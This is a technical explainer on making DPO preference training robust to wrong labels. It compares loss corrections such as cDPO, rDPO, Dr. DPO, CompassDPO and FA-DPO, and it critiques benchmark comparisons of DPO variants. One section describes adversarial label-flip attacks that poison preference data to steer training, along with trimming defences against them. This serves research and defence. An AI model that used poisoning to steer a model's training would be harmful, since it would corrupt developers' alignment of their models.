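If p̂ = 0.95, the factor is 0.9 and training is nearly the same as with DPO. If p̂ = 0.55, the factor is 0.1 and the pair starts with a weight of 0.05, compared with 0.5 under DPO. An even split gives a factor of zero, so the pair has no effect. Any factor above zero still rewards a larger margin, only more weakly, so the margin has no finite target.

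Soft labels raised the win rate on the planning task from 83.2% to 85.5% with no added errors. The team then flipped soft labels at random, so that 0.95 became 0.05:

| Random flips | DPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 83.0 | 84.3 |
| 20% | 81.5 | 82.8 |
| 30% | 79.6 | 81.1 |

GDPO outperformed DPO at every flip rate, which the paper presents as evidence that it mitigates the noise. But between 0% and 30% flips, GDPO lost 4.4 points, slightly more than DPO's 3.6. Its soft labels improved results overall without making training more resistant to flips. This makes sense because soft labels reduce the weight of pairs the judge was unsure about, whereas a random flip can reverse a confident label and leave the pair at full weight.

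Collecting several independent labels per pair deals with random mistakes more directly. If each judge is wrong 20% of the time, a majority of three is wrong about 10% of the time and a majority of five about 6%. This triples or quintuples the cost of labelling, but it may be a better use of money than tripling a dataset that already has enough varied prompts. Extra votes don't help against a bias that all the judges share. For example, averaging PaLM 2-L's two readings of a pair removes the effect of order but leaves its other biases in place.

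### Is a reward model less fragile?

Wrong labels also affect the older method, which trains a reward model and then applies reinforcement learning. The reward model learns from the same labels with the same Bradley-Terry loss, where m is the difference between its two scores. Random flips therefore shrink its ideal margins by the same amount, and flipped pairs gain weight in the same way. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) cites evidence that noisy preferences in real data disrupt reward-model training.

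When a model trained with DPO memorises a wrong label, it becomes more likely to give the bad answer. A reward model that memorises the same label scores that answer too highly, which matters only if the language model writes something similar during reinforcement learning. Developers can also test a reward model on fresh pairs and retrain it before it affects the language model. Azar's team argued that a reward model rarely fits its labels perfectly, which limits how much it memorises.

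These advantages apply mainly when labelling errors are random. If the labels consistently overrate long answers, the reward model will learn to overrate them too, and reinforcement learning will then search for answers that exploit this error on every prompt. DPO can learn the same bias from its preference pairs, as Xu's results suggest, but it doesn't sample new answers in search of a higher score.

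There is little experimental evidence on whether DPO or PPO is more fragile. Gao and colleagues expected their findings to carry over to PPO, because it optimises essentially the same objective as DPO, but they didn't test this. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) cites one of the closest comparisons, work by Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanovic that studies the robustness of both methods.

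*Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) gives weak evidence in DPO's favour. The team trained LLaMA-3.1-8B with DPO and with PPO, using three random seeds for each, and compared the changes in the model's weights. With DPO the changes were almost identical across seeds, with an average cosine similarity above 0.99 (1 means the same direction). With PPO the similarity ranged from 0.21 to 0.93, which the team thought was probably due to noise in the rewards. But they didn't flip any labels, and PPO samples new answers as it trains, so its runs would differ more than DPO's even if every label were correct.

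## Which changes make DPO robust to wrong labels?

When researchers reverse labels at random, the best results have come from methods that limit the influence of pairs whose labels conflict with the model's ranking. When the reversals follow a pattern, a method that estimates each pair's chance of being mislabelled has done far better than plain DPO, though the label errors in its tests had almost exactly the form the method assumes. The two oldest corrections, cDPO and rDPO, use a single reversal rate for the whole dataset and have had mixed results.

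Nearly all this evidence comes from experiments in which researchers added the wrong labels themselves. The results provide little information about mistakes that most labellers share, and several of the methods could make those mistakes worse.

### One flip rate for every pair

Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's original developers, proposed conservative DPO (cDPO) in 2023. It assumes that every label has the same chance ε of being wrong, and takes a weighted average of the loss for the recorded label and the loss for the opposite label:

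$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cDPO}}=-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m)-\varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)$$

cDPO subtracts ε from the pair's weight in the gradient, which becomes σ(−m) − ε. The weight reaches zero when σ(m) = 1 − ε, which for ε = 0.2 is a margin of log 4, or about 1.39. Above that margin, training on the pair lowers the margin again. Like IPO, cDPO therefore has a finite target margin even with one label per pair, which limits how far the model can memorise a wrong label.

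cDPO doesn't undo the effect of the flips, though. In the earlier case, 90% of careful judges prefer an answer and 20% of labels flip, so 74% of the observed labels favour it and plain DPO's ideal margin falls from 2.20 to 1.05. cDPO treats each of those noisy labels as uncertain, which lowers the ideal margin again, to 0.59.

Robust DPO (rDPO), from *Provably Robust DPO* by Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, goes in the other direction. It subtracts the expected effect of the flips and rescales what is left. Shashidhar, Ritik and colleagues (2025), in *Inducing Robustness in a 2-dimensional Direct Preference Optimisation Paradigm*, describe the method and build on it. Written in terms of the margin, its loss is

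$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rDPO}}=\frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m)+\varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

This loss is unbiased: its average over random flips equals the plain DPO loss on the correct label. Suppose the model ranks a pair correctly by a margin of 2 and the flip rate ε is 0.2. If the label is right, the rDPO loss is about −0.54. If the label has flipped, the recorded margin is −2 and the loss is about 2.79. The average is 0.8 × (−0.54) + 0.2 × 2.79, or about 0.13, the same as the plain DPO loss on the correct label. The opposite-label terms cancel for any margin, so with enough data rDPO targets the same model as plain DPO trained on clean labels.

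The drawback of rDPO is that its loss can fall without limit on a single pair. As the margin m grows, log σ(m) approaches zero but log σ(−m) approaches −m, so at ε = 0.2 the loss falls by about a third of a point for each extra point of margin. The gradient weight is σ(−m) + ε/(1 − 2ε), which never drops below 0.33 at this ε, whereas plain DPO's weight fades to zero. Correct labels on similar pairs can outweigh a wrong one, but if the model learns a wrong label as an isolated exception, the loss keeps pushing the margin further in the wrong direction. This should make repeated passes over a small dataset riskier with rDPO than with DPO.

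Both formulas contain the flip rate, ε, so the developer has to supply it. The table shows the ideal margin when the true rate is 20% and the developer assumes a different one. The correct margin is 2.20.

| Assumed flip rate | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (plain DPO) | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 1.39 |
| 20% | 0.59 | 2.20 |
| 30% | 0.39 | infinite |

Overestimating the flip rate is worse for rDPO than underestimating it. Only 26% of the labels for this pair go against the preferred answer, so a flip rate of 30% is impossible. If rDPO assumes that rate, the average loss no longer has a minimum.

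A single ε also describes only one kind of mistake, a reversed preference. Shashidhar and colleagues consider a variant of DPO that splits each answer into segments and scores them from 0 to 4 on qualities such as clarity and correctness. They argue that small errors in these scores are more realistic than a reversed preference. Their loss averages over random errors of up to 1 point that lower the chosen answer's scores and raise the rejected answer's.

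### Giving more weight to pairs that fit

Distributionally robust optimisation does not require specifying a flip rate. The usual version trains the model to do well on the dataset where it performs worst, out of all datasets within a set distance of the real one. This helps if the training data underrepresent some kinds of example. It can make the model worse when labels are wrong, because the pairs with the highest loss are often mislabelled and the method would give them more weight.

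Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, adapted the idea in a method called Dr. DPO. They describe it as preparing for the worst case, but their formula chooses the nearby dataset that the model fits best. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Dr.DPO}}=-\beta'\log\mathbb{E}\left[\sigma(m)^{1/\beta'}\right]$$

where β′ is a new setting, separate from β. Compared with DPO, this multiplies each pair's gradient weight by σ(m)^(1/β′) and then rescales by the average of that factor. A pair whose label contradicts the model has a small σ(m), so it loses influence.

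The effect appears in the earlier example, where 10% of labels are wrong and the model ranks the answers correctly by a margin of 2. The weights below are before rescaling, which doesn't affect the shares.

| Method | Weight of a clean pair | Weight of a flipped pair | Flipped pairs' share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.12 | 0.88 | 45% |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 2 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 23% |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 10% |
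| Dr. DPO, β′ = 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 1.5% |

At the default β′ = 1, a clean pair and a flipped pair have equal weight at any margin, so the flipped pairs' share stays at 10% throughout training. This avoids one of plain DPO's main problems with noise, the growing influence of wrong labels.

However, a pair can also have a low σ(m) because the model hasn't yet learned the preference it shows, and Dr. DPO reduces the weight of that pair too. The method also loses information about how strong a preference is. If 60% of judges prefer an answer, plain DPO's loss is lowest at a margin of 0.41. With β′ = 1, Dr. DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows, whether the majority is narrow or unanimous.

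Wu's team tested the method by training Pythia-2.8B on the Anthropic HH dataset of about 170,000 dialogues, after reversing labels at random. Accuracy is the share of test pairs that the model ranked in the same order as the dataset's own labels. The win rate is how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to the dataset's chosen answer.

| Method | Accuracy: 0% flips | 20% | 30% | 40% | Win rate: 0% | 40% |
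|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.6 | 61.3 | 58.5 | 55.2 | 54.4 | 49.0 |
| cDPO | 63.5 | 61.5 | 58.7 | 55.3 | 51.5 | 45.7 |
| rDPO | 64.4 | 62.5 | 60.6 | 57.1 | 52.2 | 53.5 |
| Dr. DPO | 66.2 | 64.2 | 62.7 | 58.8 | 56.7 | 61.7 |

Dr. DPO had the highest accuracy at every flip rate, and cDPO was almost indistinguishable from plain DPO. Dr. DPO led DPO by 2.6 points before the team flipped any labels and by 3.6 points with 40% flipped, so most of its advantage doesn't depend on the added errors. Wu and colleagues suggest that the original labels contain errors too. That's plausible for this dataset, but the result would look the same if Dr. DPO were simply a better loss.

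Dr. DPO's win rate rose by 5 points when 40% of the labels were wrong, which is strange because wrong labels shouldn't improve a model. Something other than label quality, such as answer length, may have affected GPT-4's choices. The team ruled out one simple explanation, that Dr. DPO just moves the model further from its reference. With 40% of the labels flipped, the KL divergence was 7.96 with Dr. DPO and 8.32 with DPO.

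They also tested whether tuning plain DPO's β would be enough. A smaller β helped when the SFT stage had used poor text, because it let the model move further from a bad starting point, but it didn't make up for reversed preference labels. Gao's team had already found that a larger β didn't either, so tuning β doesn't seem to solve this problem.

### Limiting a few pairs in each batch

CompassDPO, whose paper found plain DPO sensitive to flipped labels in safety data, uses the model's margins to decide which pairs to restrain. When plain DPO was run for three passes in the paper's experiments, a small number of pairs contributed a growing share of each batch's gradient, while accuracy on held-out pairs stalled or fell. Given the weights above, this pattern would be expected if many of those pairs were mislabelled.

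The method has two parts. After the first 30% of training, it picks the few pairs in each batch that the model ranks most strongly against their labels, and mixes in the loss for the opposite label:

$$\ell_i=-(1-w_i)\log\sigma(m_i)-w_i\log\sigma(-m_i)$$

This is the cDPO loss with a separate flip rate wᵢ for each pair. Most pairs have wᵢ = 0, and the average over a batch can't exceed 0.3. For a pair with a margin of −2, the gradient weight is 0.88 under plain DPO, 0.38 if wᵢ = 0.5 and −0.12 if wᵢ = 1. The negative weight means that training pushes the model slightly towards the opposite label.

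The other part limits large losses by pulling any loss above the batch's 70th percentile part of the way down to that threshold. If the threshold is 0.8 and a pair's loss is 2.0, pulling the loss halfway lowers it to 1.4 and roughly halves the pair's gradient. Each part alone improved on plain DPO, and limiting large losses helped more.

*CompassDPO* compares several methods on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, again with Pythia-2.8B and randomly flipped labels. GPT-4.1 mini judged the win rates, and the safety classifier MD-Judge measured the share of unsafe answers.

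| Method | Win rate: 0% flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | Unsafe answers: 0% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 44.2 | 45.1 | 43.2 | 41.8 | 57.1 | 69.1 |
| cDPO | 45.3 | 44.4 | 43.9 | 42.7 | 60.3 | 71.3 |
| rDPO | 46.5 | 46.3 | 44.1 | 43.0 | 57.8 | 65.7 |
| Dr. DPO | 57.4 | 56.6 | 54.8 | 52.9 | 17.0 | 32.0 |
| CompassDPO | 59.9 | 58.2 | 56.5 | 55.1 | 13.0 | 22.1 |

CompassDPO did best throughout, with Dr. DPO close behind. But CompassDPO's win rate also fell the most in the table, by 4.8 points between 0% and 30% flipped labels compared with 2.4 for plain DPO, although the paper says that CompassDPO "degrades more gracefully" than the others.

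That comparison makes DPO look more robust than it was, because DPO had gained little over the SFT model's 41.1% win rate. With 30% of labels flipped, DPO kept only about a quarter of its gain, while CompassDPO and Dr. DPO each kept about three quarters of a large one. The choice between CompassDPO and Dr. DPO matters less than the choice between either of them and cDPO or rDPO.

Results without added flips again suggest that some of these methods do more than correct labels. On Llama-3-8B, 26.6% of answers were unsafe after DPO, 37.9% after cDPO and 6.6% after rDPO. cDPO stops increasing the margin once it reaches a limit, whereas rDPO keeps increasing it, so rDPO may have done better simply because it trained the model harder to prefer safe answers. We can't tell from these results whether that or correcting errors in the original labels explains the difference. A model can also have a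 low rate of unsafe answers because it refuses harmless requests, a problem the CompassDPO team say their method doesn't specifically address.

### Estimating each pair's chance of a flip

Xu and colleagues, whose patterned flips did so much damage to plain DPO, designed flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO) for errors of that kind. A small logistic regression estimates a flip probability ε for each pair from the lengths of the answers, the probabilities the model gives them and their implicit rewards. The loss then compares the recorded label with what the model would predict after flips:

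$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{FA\text{-}DPO}}=-\log\left[(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(m)+\varepsilon\,\sigma(-m)\right]$$

FA-DPO averages two probabilities and then takes the logarithm, whereas cDPO averages two losses. If the true preference is 90% and 20% of labels are flipped, the averaged probability should equal the observed 74%, which happens when σ(m) = 0.9. The ideal margin is therefore 2.20, as it is for rDPO, but the loss can't fall below −log(0.8), or 0.22.

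At the start of training, FA-DPO gives each pair a weight of 0.5 − ε. A pair with ε = 0.2 has weight 0.3, and one with ε = 0.5 has no effect, because its label carries no information. If ε = 0.9, the weight is −0.4 and the model learns the opposite of the label.

Xu's team trained the regression and the language model in turn. In the main test they gave the regression only the length features, to imitate a developer who doesn't know exactly where errors come from. The table shows Pythia-1B's win rates against the SFT model on HH_Golden, the dialogue dataset where 10% patterned flips had made plain DPO worse than no DPO.

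| Method | 0% flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 87.0 | 34.1 | 30.0 | 21.1 | 26.9 |
| cDPO | 88.4 | 57.0 | 62.3 | 37.8 | 49.1 |
| rDPO | 77.3 | 82.8 | 53.6 | 58.1 | 54.1 |
| FA-DPO | 88.7 | 88.9 | 82.9 | 87.7 | 78.6 |

When 40% of the labels were flipped, the model trained with FA-DPO also ranked 98.8% of clean test pairs correctly, compared with 58.6% for plain DPO. On UltraFeedback, Mistral-7B's win rate at the same flip rate was 59.0% with FA-DPO and 35.4% with DPO.

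These are the largest improvements over DPO in any of the noise tests, but the test suited the method because the team created the flips with the same kind of logistic model. The regression's estimated flip probabilities had a correlation of 0.935 with the true ones, so leaving out the other features removed little useful information. With only the original UltraFeedback labels, Pythia-1B's win rate was 66.9% with FA-DPO and 67.0% with DPO, although FA-DPO ranked test pairs more accurately. If those labels contain many real errors, correcting for them didn't improve the answers.

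FA-DPO also can't represent the best-known bias in preference data, which is that labellers tend to favour the longer of two answers. This bias produces a wrong label only when the shorter answer is better, but FA-DPO's features use averages and absolute differences, so they are the same whichever answer won. The regression can still learn that labels on long answers are often wrong.

The theory has a related gap, since it doesn't cover training that starts with both the flip probabilities and the language model's preferences wrong. One proof shows that FA-DPO recovers the result of training on clean labels if the flip probabilities are right, and another shows that it learns the right flip probabilities if the model's preferences are already right. In practice, the team first trained the regression for a while on signals from the partly trained model. On HH_Golden with 20% of labels flipped,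 leaving out this warm-up lowered test accuracy from about 97–99% to 77–85%.

### Correcting labels, length and overconfidence together

DPO-COV, from Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO*, combines a correction for wrong labels with two others. It adds a length term to the margin, to stop the model learning that longer is better, and an NLL term on the chosen answer, to discourage answers far from the data. (This is a different team from the one behind reward calibration.)

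For wrong labels, it gives each pair a correction ξ that can raise the margin, with a penalty of λ for each unit of correction. If a label contradicts the model strongly enough, paying the penalty is cheaper than accepting the loss. The best correction has an exact formula:

$$|\xi|=\max\left(0,\;\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}-m\right)$$

Deriving the gradient shows that this caps the pair's weight, σ(−m), at λ. With λ = 0.7, a pair with a margin of −2 has weight 0.7, not 0.88. With λ = 0.1, every pair with a margin below 2.2 has weight 0.1, so right and wrong labels count equally until the model has learned a clear ranking. DPO-COV therefore belongs with Dr. DPO and CompassDPO, although its derivation looks quite different.

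The method's guarantee bounds how far the trained model can fall short of the best one, but it offers little protection against ordinary label noise. The bound includes the total amount of corruption divided by the number of pairs, so it shrinks at the stated rate only if total corruption grows no faster than the logarithm of the dataset size. If a fixed 10% of labels are wrong, total corruption grows in proportion to the dataset, and collecting more pairs doesn't push the bound towards zero.

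The proof assumes that rewards lie between 0 and R and requires λ to be at least σ(R). Under these conditions, no margin can be low enough to trigger the correction, so ξ is always zero and the guarantee can't be due to the correction.

Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Gemma-based model on the Argilla-7k dataset without adding any label flips. The length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 was 4.9% before preference training and 6.3% after plain DPO. The label correction alone gave 7.0%, the length term alone 7.3% and all three parts together 7.6%. If the comparison used AlpacaEval's usual 805 prompts, the 1.3-point gain over plain DPO is only about one standard error. The gain also may not come from the label correction, because the length term alone did slightly better.

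### Reversed labels as an attack

An attacker can choose which labels to reverse, so *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (October 2026) looks for a defence that works against any choice of up to K reversed labels.

The analysis uses a simplified, log-linear model. Each answer has a fixed list of numbers describing it, called features, and training changes only how much each feature counts. Let vᵢ be the chosen answer's features minus the rejected answer's. Reversing the label then changes the pair's gradient by exactly βvᵢ at every stage of training. A defender can therefore calculate how much damage each reversal could do before training starts, without knowing whether anyone has reversed it:

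$$s_i=\beta\,\|v_i\|$$

Trim-K removes the K pairs with the largest scores and trains on the rest. Soft-Trim-K keeps all the pairs but gives those K less weight. Both methods limit the influence of the pairs that an attacker would gain most by reversing, whether or not their labels are reversed. These are the pairs whose two answers differ most, so they may also be among the most informative.

The guarantee limits how far a model trained on the attacked data can be from the one plain DPO would produce on clean data. It holds whichever labels are reversed, as long as K is at least the number of reversals and the model is log-linear and stays within a limited distance of the reference. It doesn't ensure good answers or show that Trim-K beats plain DPO.

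The simplest bound for Trim-K is looser than the one for plain DPO. Suppose there are 1,000 pairs, an attacker can reverse 100 of them, the 100 largest scores are 2 and the rest are 1. Under plain DPO, the attack can change the average gradient by at most 100 × 2 / 1,000 = 0.20. For Trim-K, the simplest bound is 0.41, because it also includes the possible effect of removing 100 clean pairs. The true figure can be much lower, and the limit would be 0.11 if removing those pairs left the average clean gradient unchanged. The benefit therefore depends on how much useful information the removed pairs contained.

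The main experiments used 160,000 training pairs from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, with 48,000 labels reversed. The team represented each text by 384 fixed features from a small text-embedding model and gave the defence the correct K. They measured the KL divergence from the model trained on clean data, so lower is better. When the attack reversed the highest-scoring pairs, the divergence was 0.155 for plain DPO, 0.064 for Soft-Trim-K and 0.018 for Trim-K. But Trim-K removes exactly those pairs, so a large improvement was to be expected.

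A targeted attack, which tried to steer training towards a model of the attacker's choice, was harder to resist. The best defence combined trimming with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. It reached 0.118, compared with 0.130 for the penalty alone, so adding trimming lowered the result by about 9%. When fewer labels were reversed, the defence could do more harm than the attack.

These results cover fixed features, and the team describe their tests on small nonlinear models as preliminary. When DPO trains a whole language model, the features change during training, so a score calculated at the start may no longer identify the most dangerous pairs. For now, controlling who can edit the labels and recording changes seem more dependable than either form of trimming.

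### Filtering, relabelling or changing the loss

A developer can also remove suspect pairs or reverse their labels before training. These are extreme versions of the gradual adjustments that the loss functions make to the weights of pairs. Removing a pair gives it a weight of zero, and reversing its label trains the model in the opposite direction.

Relabelling needs a much more accurate detector than filtering does. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 labels are wrong and a detector catches 80% of them. The result depends on how many correct labels it also flags:

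| Correct labels flagged by mistake | After filtering | After relabelling |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (180 pairs) | 9,020 pairs, 2.2% wrong | 10,000 pairs, 3.8% wrong |
| 10% (900 pairs) | 8,300 pairs, 2.4% wrong | 10,000 pairs, 11% wrong |

In the second row, relabelling adds more errors than it fixes, because the detector flags more correct labels than wrong ones. Relabelling reduces errors only if more than half of the flagged labels are wrong. Filtering instead removes some clean pairs, which are unlikely to be a random sample. A detector tends to flag hard or unusual pairs, so the model may learn less about them from the remaining data.

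The main advantage of filtering is that developers can inspect the result by reading a sample of the flagged pairs and estimating how many are really wrong. They can also reuse the cleaned dataset with any training method. But filtering often needs an outside scoring model, and Gao's experiments showed that even a near-ideal one helps only when errors fall on close pairs. A modified loss needs no such model and can treat a pair differently as training goes on. However, these changes are spread over thousands of gradient steps, so developers are unlikely to notice if the loss suppresses a useful minority of the data.

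A developer could combine the two approaches by sending the pairs with the most negative margins to human reviewers, correcting the labels that are clearly wrong and using a method such as Dr. DPO on the remaining pairs. The margins should come from an early checkpoint, before the model has memorised individual labels. A memorised wrong label can have a large positive margin, so this check can miss it.

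### What remains unsolved

Developers can't work out the flip rate from the labels alone. If 74% of labels favour an answer, the true preference may be 90% with 20% flips, 80% with 10% flips or 74% with none. A developer can estimate the rate by asking careful reviewers to judge a random sample again. If they find that 20% of 500 labels are wrong, the standard error is about 1.8 percentage points, which is accurate enough for cDPO or rDPO. But the estimate assumes that the reviewers are right and that every disagreement is a mistake rather than a difference in taste. It also gives only an average, which helped little in Xu's experiments when errors were concentrated on certain pairs. On UltraFeedback with 40% patterned flips, rDPO ranked 47.7% of test pairs correctly, compared with 51.9% for plain DPO.

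Errors that most annotators share are even harder to correct. Dr. DPO, CompassDPO and DPO-COV all treat a label as more likely to be wrong when the model prefers the other answer, but the model learned its preferences from the other labels. In the earlier example, where labellers mislabelled 60% of the pairs in which the better answer was much shorter, plain DPO would learn a slight preference for the worse answer. Dr. DPO with β′ = 1 would keep strengthening that preference and give the correct labels less and less weight. Only information from outside the dataset can correct this, such as expert judgements, verifiable rewards or labellers who don't share the bias.

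It's also unclear how much the methods help with naturally occurring mistakes. Researchers flip labels artificially so they know which ones are wrong, but they choose the flips at random or by a rule they wrote. In tests without added flips, FA-DPO's win rates were within two points of plain DPO's, DPO-COV's gain was small, and the larger gains of Dr. DPO and CompassDPO may have come from something other than noise correction.

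For a more realistic test, researchers could have several independent experts relabel a few thousand pairs from a dataset with ordinary single labels. They could then train one model on the original labels of those pairs with plain DPO, a second on the same labels with a robust loss and a third on the experts' labels, and compare the models' answers. The gap between the first and third models would show how much harm real labelling mistakes do, and the second model's improvement over the first would show how much of that harm the robust loss prevents.

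## Do the modified methods beat plain DPO in controlled comparisons?

The modified methods do not reliably beat plain DPO. In the most extensive test of the loss alone, none of 19 alternatives beat it on GSM8K after correction for the number of tests, although the test could have detected only very large gains. Other comparisons rank the methods differently. Sampling new answers during training has helped more consistently than changing the loss. At least one current developer uses DPO as a step before reinforcement learning.

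### Why developers' own comparisons mislead

Most of the results so far come from teams that compared DPO with their own method, and these teams have more reason to tune the new method carefully than the baseline. Suppose GSM8K scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, which is realistic for a small model. If a team tries ten versions of a method that is no better than DPO and compares the best one with a single DPO run, it can expect a lead of about 3.5 points.

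Comparing single runs is unreliable even without tuning. With the same variation, two runs of one method would differ by 2.6 points on average. Using a baseline from another paper is even less reliable, as the two conflicting GSM8K results for DPO on Llama-3-8B showed.

*Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) is a typical case. Its two new methods have the two highest MT-Bench averages over four models, 9.18 and 9.10, against 9.05 for plain DPO. The new version of DPO leads the original by 0.1 on three models and trails it by 0.1 on the fourth. These are the smallest differences the table can show, since it gives scores to only one decimal place.

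### Twenty losses, one setup

In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) compared 20 losses, including plain DPO, using the same software and data. Li trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 Instruct on preference pairs drawn from the model's own solutions to GSM8K's training problems, and ran each loss with five different random seeds. The table shows some of the results.

| Loss | GSM8K | Difference from DPO | p-value |
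|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9 | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPO-Positive | 53.6 | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.4 | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| cDPO | 50.7 | +1.0 | 0.49 |
| KTO | 50.5 | +0.7 | 0.62 |
| Plain DPO | 49.8 | | |
| SimPO | 38.2 | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

Of the 19 alternatives, 11 had a higher average than plain DPO and eight had a lower one. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two losses were equally good. Researchers usually call a result significant if p is below 0.05, which means accepting a false alarm in one out of 20 tests when the losses are equally good.

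That risk adds up over many tests. With 19 independent tests of losses that make no difference, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or about 62%. (Li's tests all share the same DPO runs, so they aren't independent and the true figure will differ somewhat.) The Bonferroni correction, which Li used, divides the threshold by the number of tests:

$$\frac{0.05}{19}\approx0.0026$$

This keeps the overall risk of a false positive at 5% or less. ORPO's p-value of 0.013 would be significant if ORPO had been the only method tested, but it is five times the corrected threshold. Only SimPO differs significantly from DPO after the correction, and it performed worse. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which is less strict than Bonferroni, gives the same result for these p-values.

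### What the study can't rule out

Failing to detect a gain doesn't show that none exists. The paper claims an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference, which is far too optimistic. With five runs per loss and a standard deviation of 2.3 points, a rough calculation suggests that a difference would have to be 7 to 8 points to have that chance of being detected under the corrected threshold. The study would usually have missed a 4-point advantage for ORPO over DPO. Li estimates that the choice of loss is worth about one point and advises practitioners to use plain DPO. That advice is a reasonable default, but the data don't support such a small estimate.

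A software bug makes the p-values doubtful. After the experiments, Li discovered that the program did not use the random seed when it shuffled the training data. For 12 of the 20 loss functions, all five runs ended at exactly the same training loss, so they may have been copies of one run. Yet the paper reports a spread in accuracy for every loss function and doesn't explain where it came from in those 12 cases.

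Li fixed the bug and retrained five methods with three seeds each. SFT on GSM8K's worked solutions scored 54.4%, IPO 52.2%, KTO 51.2%, plain DPO 49.1% and SimPO 38.7%. The worst IPO run scored 2.4 points higher than the best DPO run. Three runs per method on one benchmark are weak evidence for IPO, but they are cleaner than the original runs and conflict with the claim that changing the loss achieves nothing.

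The settings may also have disadvantaged some methods. Li did not tune each loss separately, and ran SimPO with β = 0.1 and a target margin of 0.5. SimPO multiplies the difference in average log-probability per token by β, so the difference must reach 5 to meet the target. A typical token in the chosen answer would then have to be about 148 times as probable as one in the rejected answer. The loss therefore keeps pushing the two answers' probabilities apart strongly throughout training, which could explain much of SimPO's poor score.

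The study is also limited because Li worked alone and tested only one model family. The pairs came from problems with known answers, and Li added no wrong labels, so cDPO and the other noise corrections had little to correct. The results therefore don't show whether those methods help when labels are unreliable.

### When the scoring rule picks the winner

Li also trained larger models and scored their GSM8K answers with both a strict and a lenient rule for finding the final number. These scores come from the runs before the bug fix:

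| Model | Training | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | None | 10.7 | 62.9 |
| | SFT | 18.0 | 44.3 |
| | DPO | 16.5 | 42.9 |
| | SimPO | 6.9 | 40.6 |
| 7 billion parameters | SFT | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| | DPO | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| | SimPO | 85.8 | 81.0 |

DPO raised the 3-billion-parameter model's score by 6 points under the strict rule but lowered it by 20 under the lenient rule. SFT shows the same reversal, so the effect isn't specific to DPO. Whether training helped here depends on the scoring rule, and the studies of Llama 3 didn't score their models under both.

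The paper's most striking result, SimPO's rise from worst at 1.5 billion parameters to best at 7 billion, also depends on the scoring rule. With lenient scoring, DPO leads SimPO by 4 points at the larger size. The 7-billion-parameter results also come from effectively single runs, because the bug made repeated runs identical. Training at that size updated only small adapters.

The differences between methods disappeared on harder problems. At 1.5 billion parameters, five methods' scores spanned 19 points on GSM8K but ranged only from 26.5% to 27.0% on MATH, a gap smaller than the standard error of one score. One explanation is that training on GSM8K pairs mostly taught the models how to present a GSM8K answer, and some methods taught this better than others.

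### Other comparisons give other rankings

*RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, a Google study by Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), addressed the tuning problem by giving each method the same budget and trying three values for each of three settings, with more than 3,500 training runs in total. The team trained Gemma models with 2 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts and to hold helpful, harmless dialogues. They then used a 7-billion-parameter model to compare the best version of each method with the SFT model on 200 prompts.

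| Method | Win rate: summaries | Win rate: dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 69 | 69 |
| IPO | 69 | 51 |
| KTO | 57 | 59 |
| PPO | 58 | 59 |
| GRPO | 75 | 68 |

With 200 prompts, the difference between two of these win rates has a standard error of nearly 5 points, and the judge was right only about 70% of the time. The six-point lead of GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) on summaries could therefore be chance, but IPO's 18-point deficit on dialogues is too large to be chance. For most methods, including DPO, the best learning rate was at or near the lowest tested, which agrees with the earlier evidence that DPO works best with gentle updates.

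Spangher and colleagues used an online version of DPO, which collects new preference pairs during training. This limits what we can conclude about ordinary DPO from these results. They also didn't test maths.

Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, trained three instruction-tuned models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on UltraFeedback with six methods. Most MT-Bench scores stayed within 0.3 points of the starting model's. PPO scored highest on SmolLM3, SimPO on Llama 3.2 and DPO on Qwen3, but the margins were too small to mean much on a benchmark of 80 questions.

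ORPO was the exception. It lowered Llama 3.2's score from 6.33 to 2.12 and Qwen3's from 7.35 to 5.41, while SmolLM3's barely changed. The drop to 2.12 looks more like a failed training run than a typical effect of the method. Still, ORPO ranked last here, although it ranked first among the 20 losses Li compared.

Plain DPO won few of these comparisons but never failed badly, while SimPO, IPO and ORPO each failed badly in at least one setup. For a developer who doesn't have the resources to tune several methods, that is a better argument for plain DPO than any single ranking.

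### Fixed pairs or fresh answers?

Ordinary DPO is called offline because it trains on fixed pairs, while online methods sample new answers from the model as it learns. GRPO, for instance, samples a group of answers to each prompt, scores them and subtracts the group's average from each score. If one solution out of four is correct, the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0 and the average is 0.25. Training then raises the probability of the correct solution with a weight of 0.75 and lowers the probability of each incorrect one with a weight of 0.25.

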